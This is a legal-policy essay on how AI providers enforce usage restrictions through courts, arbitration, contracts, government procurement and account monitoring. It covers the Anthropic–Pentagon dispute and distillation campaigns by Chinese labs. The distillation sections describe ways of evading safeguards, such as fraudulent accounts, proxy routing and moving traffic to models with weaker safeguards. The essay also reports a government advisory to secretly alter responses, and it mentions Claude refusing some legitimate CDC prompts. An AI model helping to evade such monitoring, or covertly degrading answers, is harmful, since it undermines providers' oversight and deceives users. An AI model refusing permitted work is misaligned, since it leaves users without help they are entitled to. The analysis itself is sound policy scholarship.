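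The 2022 guidelines don't apply to judgments on intellectual property, unfair competition or antitrust. A judgment on a plain contract claim is therefore easier to enforce in China than one on the trademark and unfair-competition claims that Google used against the Outsider group. The guidelines also exclude foreign orders that only preserve the status quo until trial, so the provider can't use them to enforce an American preliminary injunction.

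**Grounds for refusal.** Under Article 300, a Chinese court must refuse a foreign judgment in any of five situations:

- The foreign court lacked jurisdiction under the tests in Article 301.
- The defendant was not lawfully summoned or had no reasonable chance to argue its case.
- The winner obtained the judgment by fraud.
- A Chinese court has already decided the same dispute, or has recognized a third country's judgment on it.
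- Enforcement would violate basic principles of Chinese law or harm the state's sovereignty, security or public interest.

Article 301 requires the foreign court to have a suitable connection with the dispute. A clause choosing California courts, where the provider is based, should meet this requirement if the provider can prove that the company accepted it.

The rule about earlier Chinese decisions gives the company a reason to sue first. It could ask a Chinese court to declare the training ban void under Article 850 of the Civil Code, the rule against monopolizing technology. Chinese courts can decline a case when the parties have chosen a foreign court exclusively, unless the dispute touches China's sovereignty, security or public interest. SAS had the same problem in England, where a local court ruled on the contract first.

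**Excess damages.** Under the 2022 guidelines, a Chinese court may refuse to enforce the part of a foreign award that clearly exceeds the actual loss. The provider would probably lose its $1.5 million in punitive damages but keep its claim to the $520,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a California judgment the same way in 1992, enforcing the compensation but refusing $400,000 in punitive damages. This approach is better for the creditor than the British statute, which kept SAS from enforcing even the compensatory part of its unfair-practices award.

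**Public policy.** This ground for refusing enforcement is the hardest to predict. A Chinese court isn't supposed to retry the case, and a foreign judgment doesn't violate basic principles just because Chinese law would have produced a different result. The defendant would argue that the right to do further research on a technology is one of those principles. That argument would probably fail for an ordinary software firm. But if the defendant is one of China's leading AI developers and the American government has publicly accused it of theft, the court could easily refuse enforcement by citing security or the public interest.

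If the provider clears every obstacle, the court can seize money from the company's accounts. An order to delete the model would be harder to enforce. Chinese courts have mostly enforced foreign judgments for sums of money, and an order to destroy a developer's product would raise the public-interest question most sharply.

### The same claim as an arbitral award

The provider would do better with an arbitral award than with a court judgment. The US, China and every EU member state belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce one another's awards. The Beijing court wouldn't have to consider reciprocity and could refuse only on the convention's short list of grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, a lack of proper notice, a decision outside the arbitrator's authority, or a conflict with public policy. A lower Chinese court needs approval from the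 Supreme People's Court to refuse a foreign award, whereas it needs that approval to enforce a foreign judgment that depends on reciprocity.

Chinese courts also read the public-policy ground narrowly. In 2003 the Supreme People's Court considered an award over futures trades that a Chinese firm had not been authorized to make. It accepted that the trades broke mandatory Chinese rules but held that this alone didn't make enforcing the award contrary to public policy. The provider would rely on that reasoning if the company raised Article 850.

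Notice is easier too, because the parties can agree on how to give it. In *Rockefeller v. SinoType* (2020), a Chinese company had agreed to arbitrate in Los Angeles and to accept notices by courier and email. It didn't take part in the arbitration, which ended in a $414 million award against it. California's Supreme Court held that the parties had waived formal service, so the Hague Service Convention didn't apply. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed notice to a customer's account email address and treated it as given when sent. Anthropic's terms allow electronic notice in general but not for a demand to arbitrate, so Anthropic needs a real postal address to make that demand, and a customer who registered falsely may not have supplied one.

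False registration can leave the provider with an award it can't collect. An award binds the parties named in it, and a Chinese court won't normally add another company at the enforcement stage. If the accounts belonged to a shell company in Singapore with no money, the provider must name the Beijing company in the arbitration and persuade the arbitrator that that company was the real customer.

The damages could also be low. Anthropic's terms exclude indirect losses, "including lost profits", for both sides, in addition to the cap of a year's fees. In *SAS*, the Fourth Circuit treated lost profits as a direct loss from breaking a ban on reverse engineering, so Anthropic could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover them here. But the clause names lost profits expressly, so the argument isn't strong. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was better drafted for recovering damages. Its exclusion of lost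 profits didn't apply when a customer broke the usage restrictions, and its cap didn't apply to wilful misconduct, which plainly includes deliberate distillation through fake accounts.

Neither provider's clause helps stop the company from moving its money during the arbitration. Courts in mainland China generally don't freeze assets in support of arbitrations held abroad. Since 2019, however, they have frozen assets for arbitrations that recognized institutions administer in Hong Kong, under an arrangement between the two legal systems. A provider that seriously expected to collect from mainland companies could choose Hong Kong arbitration for those customers.

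### Barred customers and blocking rules

American providers don't accept Chinese customers, which is a good reason not to write a special clause for them. Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate a list of supported countries and regions, and mainland China isn't on it. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies controlled by owners in unsupported places. OpenAI's list of supported countries also leaves out mainland China.

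The ban on access from China is a clear contract term, and a company that breaks it looks dishonest. The ban also makes the company hard to identify, because anyone in Beijing who wants an account must hide their location. It weakens the provider's claim for damages too, because the provider can't say that it lost customers in a market it refuses to serve and has to show that it lost sales elsewhere.

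In a Chinese court, the company could use the bar in its defense, arguing that it is being asked to pay damages under a contract that treats Chinese companies as a threat. The provider could answer that the company accepted the terms and took the answers anyway. That reply is strong in contract law but weaker if the case becomes political.

Under its 2021 blocking rules, China's Commerce Ministry can order Chinese companies not to comply with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict their dealings with third countries. Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also passed in 2021, the government can freeze assets and ban transactions, and Chinese companies can sue organizations that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. State Council rules in force since May 2025 allow countermeasures against countries that use intellectual property disputes as a pretext to contain China.

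All of these target the acts of foreign governments, and none forbids a Chinese court from enforcing a private judgment for breach of contract. But a provider's ban on Chinese customers partly follows American policy, so a distiller could claim that the provider is carrying out a discriminatory measure and sue in China for its own losses.

China's Data Security Law is a more immediate problem for a provider's case because it prohibits companies from giving a foreign court data stored in China without official approval. The best evidence of distillation is the accused company's own training data, and if an American judge orders the company to produce it, the company will reply that Chinese law forbids it. The judge can then assume that the withheld data would have hurt the company's case and rule against it, but the provider would have to defend that judgment before a Chinese court.

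China has also warned of "countermeasures" if the US tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, September 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have little business in China to lose. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, has staff and customers there, so it has more reason to avoid a public lawsuit against a Chinese developer.

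## Negotiated contracts and government customers

A provider can avoid many of the problems of standard terms by negotiating a contract with the customer. Lawyers on both sides read the text and someone with authority signs it, so the customer can't argue later that the notice was too small. The provider also learns who the customer is and where it keeps its money.

Fairness review mostly doesn't apply to negotiated contracts, because the EU, German and Chinese rules on unfair terms don't cover terms that the parties really negotiated. A California customer with its own lawyers would struggle to prove the procedural element of unconscionability. In Germany, though, a supplier that merely explains why a clause can't change hasn't negotiated it. Mandatory law, such as Article 850 of China's Civil Code and EU competition law, still applies to negotiated terms.

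Copyright law is also less likely to preempt negotiated restrictions, at least under Judge Alsup's approach in *X v. Bright Data*, which addressed mass terms. A training ban that a customer accepted in exchange for a lower price is easier to defend. A judge who followed the Second Circuit might give the negotiation less weight, because the promise restricts the same thing whether or not the parties negotiated it.

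Audit rights may be the biggest gain from negotiating a contract. Under standard terms, a provider usually has only its own logs. A negotiated contract can require the customer to record which data went into each model and let an independent auditor inspect those records. It can also define exceptions precisely, for example by naming the laboratory, approved project and staff permitted to research a virus's transmissibility.

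A weakness of negotiated contracts is that the parties may disagree about what the words mean. The rule that ambiguous terms are read against the drafter is much less useful when both sides worked on the text, so a judge has to work out what they intended from the wording, the drafts and their later behaviour.

### *Fastcase v. Alexi*

Fastcase runs a legal research database of tagged court decisions, which it says took decades and millions of dollars to build. In 2021 it licensed the data to Alexi, which used AI to find relevant passages and had human lawyers check the resulting memos for clients. The licence allowed Alexi to use the data only for "internal research purposes" and prohibited commercial use, any use competing with Fastcase, and publishing or distributing the data.

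Alexi later launched a generative AI product for legal research. Fastcase ended the licence and sued in federal court in Washington in November 2025 for breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets and misuse of its brand. According to Proskauer, Fastcase did not bring copyright claims because copyright doesn't protect the disputed material.

Fastcase argues that Alexi broke the licence by training a competing product on the data and by showing users the full text of cases. Alexi replies that the agreement was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for generative AI. It also argues that writing memos with AI fits the terms and the companies' past dealings.

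Both readings have a problem. Alexi was already selling its memos when it signed, so a literal ban on commercial use would have prohibited the business it presumably wanted the data for. But the ban on competing uses applies whatever the technology, and Alexi's new product looks much more like Fastcase's than the old memo service did.

The court has ruled only on Alexi's request for an emergency order restoring its access to the data. The judge refused it on December 18, 2025, because the harm Alexi claimed was "too speculative". No court appears to have ruled since on what "internal research purposes" means. Proskauer also asks whether a contract can restrict AI training on public-domain material at all.

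In another dispute over access to data in the same industry, Clio sued in November 2026 to avoid having to resume a case-law feed to ROSS Intelligence, according to Ambrogi (2026), *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead*. Clio had acquired Fastcase's parent company in 2025. ROSS is a legal research startup that shut down in 2021 and now appears to be trying to revive itself.

Proskauer advises naming each permitted and forbidden AI use separately, such as training a model, fine-tuning it or retrieving documents to support an answer, and expressly addressing future technology. AI providers face the same drafting problem with words like "surveillance" and "autonomous".

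### A customer that can change the rules

A government can change its own procurement rules. US rules have long required agencies to buy commercial software under the vendor's usual licence if that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. In March, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a similar clause for its own AI contracts.

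Two older doctrines also favor the US government:

- **Termination for convenience** lets the government end a contract whenever that suits it. It then pays for the work done and some costs, but not for the profit the vendor expected.
- **Sovereign immunity** means that people can sue the government only where it has consented. It has consented to contract claims for money, but generally not to orders that force it to keep a promise.

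A vendor that caught an agency breaking a usage restriction could claim damages, though these might be close to zero, and probably couldn't get an injunction.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over two restrictions on Claude. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), in March 2025 the Department began using versions of Claude made for national security work through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025, it also gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

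The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see or block the Department's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once it was installed. For work done through partner companies, the partners had agreed to the policy, so Anthropic also faced the privity problem that arises with any customer's end users.

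In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The Pentagon considered the limits unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

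On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

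### Two statutes and two rulings

The Department relied on two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
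| Ruling | Set aside, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Latest known position | Designation set aside | Exclusion in force; rehearing request undecided on November 20 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that the company didn't meet section 3252's definition, which concerns sabotage or similar subversion. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority by banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic, but accepted that the Department may choose any AI vendor it likes.

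By contrast, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the law to cover the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't keep using old versions forever.

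The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its speech. Lin cited the government's own statement in a filing that the Department feared hidden changes to Claude whatever its contract rights were. She concluded that accepting the Department's terms wouldn't have protected Anthropic. Her evidence is strong, but it doesn't resolve the separate question about the 2018 law's definition. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower statute.

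Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought that "manipulate" requires deliberate subversion or deception, and that Congress hadn't meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of usage restrictions. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, likewise objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

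On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

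The exclusion is narrower than Hegseth first announced. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told Lin the section 3252 designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other work, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system. Even so, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect. Few customers can put that much pressure on a provider to drop a term.

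Neither case was about enforcing the two limits. Anthropic didn't sue the Department for breaking them, and because it couldn't see the Department's prompts, it would have had little evidence of any breach.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department just as the break with Anthropic became public. The published excerpts allow the Department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, with some limits. The models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added that, consistent with applicable law, the models would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of US persons. The added text mentions tracking people through personal data bought from commercial suppliers.

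| Use | Anthropic's limits | The Department's "all lawful uses" | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Allowed if lawful | Barred where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | Allowed if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable law |

The main legal criticism is that the weapons clause forbids almost nothing that the law allows. The Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A weapon that chose its own targets could therefore comply with both the directive and OpenAI's contract. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, concluded that the first published text gave OpenAI no independent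 right to forbid lawful uses, a right Anthropic had wanted.

OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed, so later changes couldn't loosen it. That would protect the restrictions if a court agreed. But a clause about what "Department policy requires" can easily mean the policy at the time of use, and the Department writes that policy.

The revision strengthened the surveillance clause. If an agency bought the phone locations of a million Americans and asked a model who attended a protest, an "all lawful uses" clause might permit it, because the law is unsettled on whether agencies need a warrant for data they buy. Anthropic's ban would cover this use, and OpenAI's revised terms appear to cover it too. But if the agency was looking for a foreign spy and the model tracked Americans in the process, the word "intentionally" would give the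 Department a good defence.

OpenAI relied partly on technical measures instead. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. In an internal memo that became public, Amodei called the deal's supposed "safety layer" "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his view should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI's approach at least gives it some way to notice or block a forbidden use, which Anthropic's contract did not.

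### Should a vendor limit lawful uses?

The government argues that elected officials and Congress decide what the military may do, and that a company shouldn't add its own prohibitions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders can't be sure what will work if a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

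Some evidence supports that worry. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but an army in combat may not have time to wait for a fix.

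Anthropic replies that it accepted the military's authority over military decisions and only declined to sell its product for two purposes. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another vendor. He also based the weapons limit on Claude's reliability, which Anthropic knows better than its customer does. And if existing law already prevented these uses, as the Pentagon said, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting the limits.

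The government has the better case for refusing the terms, because a ban on "mass surveillance" is open to wide interpretation and officials have good reason not to let a supplier's interpretation bind them during a war. It has a weaker case for punishing the supplier, since it could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere. Notice & Comment, a blog from the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also notes that the Department used a rarely invoked law instead of ordinary procurement channels.

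In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Constantin (2026) thinks the dispute couldn't take the same form in Europe. European governments still have ways to resist a vendor's limits. An EU directive on defence procurement lets them exclude a supplier that isn't reliable enough to protect national security, and French public bodies can change or end many of their contracts in the public interest if they pay compensation. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not replace a limit that a vendor gave up.

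A Chinese provider would have even less room to refuse. China's Government Procurement Law requires the parties to change or end a contract if continuing it would harm the state or the public interest. The National Intelligence Law also obliges organizations to support state intelligence work, regardless of their contract terms.

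## Enforcement without a court

A provider can monitor ordinary accounts much more closely than Anthropic could monitor the Department of Defense, because every prompt passes through its servers. It can also refuse to answer further prompts. Providers have enforced their usage restrictions almost entirely through this monitoring and refusal, which is quick and needs no judge but works badly against anyone who can return under another name.

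### What a provider can do by itself

Providers' terms and privacy policies generally let them check conversations for signs of abuse. Classifiers, small models trained to recognize forbidden requests, scan the traffic, and people review some of the flagged material. The provider can then block an answer, ask the customer for identification, or close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude up to August, says the company may demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of a connection from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that don't provide this proof.

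A provider's privacy promises can limit its monitoring. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, which means that the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. This protects sensitive data such as a hospital's patient records, but it can also keep the provider from investigating misuse. Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists in unsupported countries had sent its traffic through such an arrangement, so the content couldn't be reviewed later.

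Bans by region are the easiest to apply because the provider doesn't have to judge anyone's purpose. The same report describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. In two of them, involving toxins and venoms, Anthropic's classifiers let most of the work through because it could lead to medicines as easily as to weapons. Anthropic closed the accounts because the researchers were in unsupported regions. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, so it would have had difficulty making a case under its weapons ban. A scientist doing the same work in a supported region might well have kept the account.

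Providers also pass on what they find. Anthropic, for example, shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. US law limits when some communications companies can voluntarily give customers' messages to the government, with exceptions for life-threatening emergencies and for protecting the company's own property. It is unsettled whether that law covers chatbot providers. In the EU, a provider needs a legal basis under data protection law to give a competitor a suspected user's name.

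A provider mostly decides for itself when to call the police. In June 2025, OpenAI closed a Canadian user's account over violent content. Its staff considered alerting the police but saw no credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said she had opened a second account, and it lowered its threshold for contacting the police.

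### Notice, reasons and appeals

American courts usually accept terms that let a company close an account without giving reasons, whereas Germany's top civil court required Facebook to warn users and hear their reply. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) adds duties for some online services, and which duties apply depends on the type of service:

- **Any intermediary service**, such as a network or a host, must explain its restrictions in its terms and apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights.
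- **A hosting service**, which stores information that users provide, must also give reasons when it removes content or closes an account because a user's content was illegal or broke the terms.
- **An online platform**, which spreads users' content to the public, must also accept complaints for at least six months and may not decide them by software alone. Users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. Small companies are mostly exempt.

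Hugging Face, which publishes models that its users upload, fits the definition of a platform fairly easily. If it removes a model for breaking its rules, the uploader is normally entitled to reasons and an appeal. A private conversation with a chatbot is a harder case. The provider stores what the user typed, which looks like hosting, but the user wants an answer rather than storage, and the model wrote part of the text. A chatbot's public features, such as a store where users share customized versions, are closer to a platform.

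Classifying a chatbot as a host wouldn't protect a user who is seeking a weapon. The provider could cut the user off at once, because it would only have to give its reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. It would also have to tell the authorities promptly if it suspected a crime threatening someone's life or safety, and in this example that duty would matter more than the user's right to an explanation.

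### The distillation campaigns

The largest test of enforcement without a court became public on February 23, 2026, when Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

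In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. The accusation came in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In the letter, Anthropic asked for tighter limits on chip exports and for laws penalizing developers that run such operations, Quartz (2026) reported. By September, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese companies.

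| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

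The seventh company, SenseTime, bought conversations that intermediaries had recorded. A rule against opening fake accounts doesn't cover such purchases, which Martindale calls harder to stop than direct collection. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to gather conversations.

The counts are a rough measure of training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own models' work. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests and kept at least some of the results. The counts also cover different periods. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have reached its February total in about four hours, so either the campaign had grown enormously, Anthropic had become much better at detecting it, or both.

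A provider's monitoring can also reveal a lot about people who never accepted its terms. In the relayed requests, Anthropic could read internal documents and live passwords belonging to Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers, who thought they were using a Chinese model.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February, it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used outside routing services to disguise their access, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. On September 30, it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

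### Whether bans stop the labs

Anthropic named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February, and by the summer both were back at a larger scale. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its requests to a second group.

Technical measures worked somewhat better. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, after safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu's staff then moved the campaign to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

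*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a theoretical paper by an economist at Georgia Tech, helps explain why account bans deter so little. In its model, if a provider can reliably detect distillation, a large enough finite penalty always prevents it completely. If a lab gains $10 million from distilling and has a one-in-two chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $20 million. A ban costs the lab only what it spends on opening more accounts, and a provider can't impose a fine without a court or a government.

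OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have tried to improve their detection by sharing information on distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies aren't sure how much they can share under antitrust law, according to The Slop, a site that appears to summarize Bloomberg's reporting. Warning each other about a pattern of fake accounts should be fairly safe, because the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. An agreement not to serve a particular company is riskier, because competitors would be jointly refusing to deal with a rival.

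The US government gave its support on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government likely knew. They advised American providers to look for abnormal accounts and traffic, share intelligence across companies, and "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers.

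The advice to alter responses is troubling for customers who are suspected by mistake. Unlike customers whose accounts are closed, they may rely on the worsened answers without knowing they have anything to complain about or appeal. In Europe, secretly worsening answers would probably also breach the provider's contract, unless the terms clearly allowed it and passed the fairness test.

### The Chinese replies, and how much distillation explains

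Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment on the June letter. Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute of SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too, told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that distillation is a common way to compress models and that Anthropic was kicking away the ladder. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) also reports his view that Anthropic is using litigation to protect a monopoly, though Anthropic had not sued anyone it named. In July, Beijing in turn accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

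This reply is right that distillation can be legitimate, and American officials and companies agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that using distillation to make smaller models is legitimate but covert industrial campaigns are not, Asia Times reported. In a joint letter of July 24, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers not to confuse the technique with unauthorized access to data (Caixin Global, 2026). But the legitimacy of distillation doesn't rebut the allegation of fake accounts.

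How much the campaigns contributed is much less certain. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", but give no measurement to support this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Just Security, which favors sanctions, accepts that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

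The advisory is also inconsistent about dates. The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The first versions of R1 and V3 came out long before that, so these two models could only have helped with later versions. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in their data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

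Some evidence suggests that distillation does help. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, which suggests it thought distillation was useful (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Distillation has probably saved the accused companies a good deal of time and money, but no published evidence shows whether it accounts for a tenth of their progress or most of it.

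### Why no provider has sued

No provider appears to have sued a lab over distillation as of early December 2026. Three explanations are plausible, and they don't apply equally to every lab.

An intellectual-property specialist told Caixin that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. That can't be the whole reason, since a court can decide whether someone registered under a false name without defining distillation. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, thinks a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed on the facts the labs describe, and that breaking terms of service isn't theft. It accepts that false identities, which the Chinese campaigns relied on, could support a computer-fraud claim.

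**Unreachable defendants.** Variant calls a claim against the Chinese labs "a right without a remedy". This fits DeepSeek and Moonshot well because their assets are mostly in China, but it fits MiniMax and Alibaba less well. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a California federal court in September 2025 over its video generator. Alibaba's cloud business runs data centers in the US, and a provider could collect from those assets if it connected the campaign to the company in the group that owns them.

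Unlike the studios that sued MiniMax, which own copyrights, an AI provider would have to ask the judge to enforce a contractual limit on text it doesn't own. A loss could show every American competitor that the ban is unenforceable. The defendant would also bring up the provider's own data collection. Fortune (2026) reported that critics did this when Anthropic first accused the labs. Anthropic has already argued in Reddit's lawsuit that copyright law displaces claims like these. A lawsuit would also let the defendant demand evidence of how the provider detects fake accounts.

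I think the risk of a bad precedent better explains the lack of lawsuits against Alibaba and MiniMax than the difficulty of collecting damages does. A provider could reduce that risk by suing only over false registration and not over the training ban, but it could then recover little more than the cost of running and investigating the accounts.

Lobbying offers more. Current export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation on this scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, so the companies have asked for new rules. Just Security proposes that the Commerce Department first restrict exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and that the president then sanction them in stages if they continue. These measures don't require a contract, a proven loss or a foreign court. But China could retaliate, for example by limiting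 exports of rare earths. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the US can stop the trade at all.

### What the ban figures show about dangerous use

There are far fewer published figures on dangerous use than on distillation. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies since February 2024. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, which it traced to China, that tried to influence the American debate about data centers. Anthropic chose the five biology cases in its September report as notable examples. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science but some with possible military uses.

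American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. No similar law requires providers to count attempts to get help with weapons.

Even complete ban totals wouldn't show how many breaches went unnoticed. A provider that closes 100 accounts for seeking weapons uplift may have missed about 11 others if it catches nine in ten, or 900 if it catches one in ten. A rise in the total could mean more misuse or better detection. Providers could learn more by having testers open accounts, imitate dangerous users and record how many of those accounts the monitoring catches.

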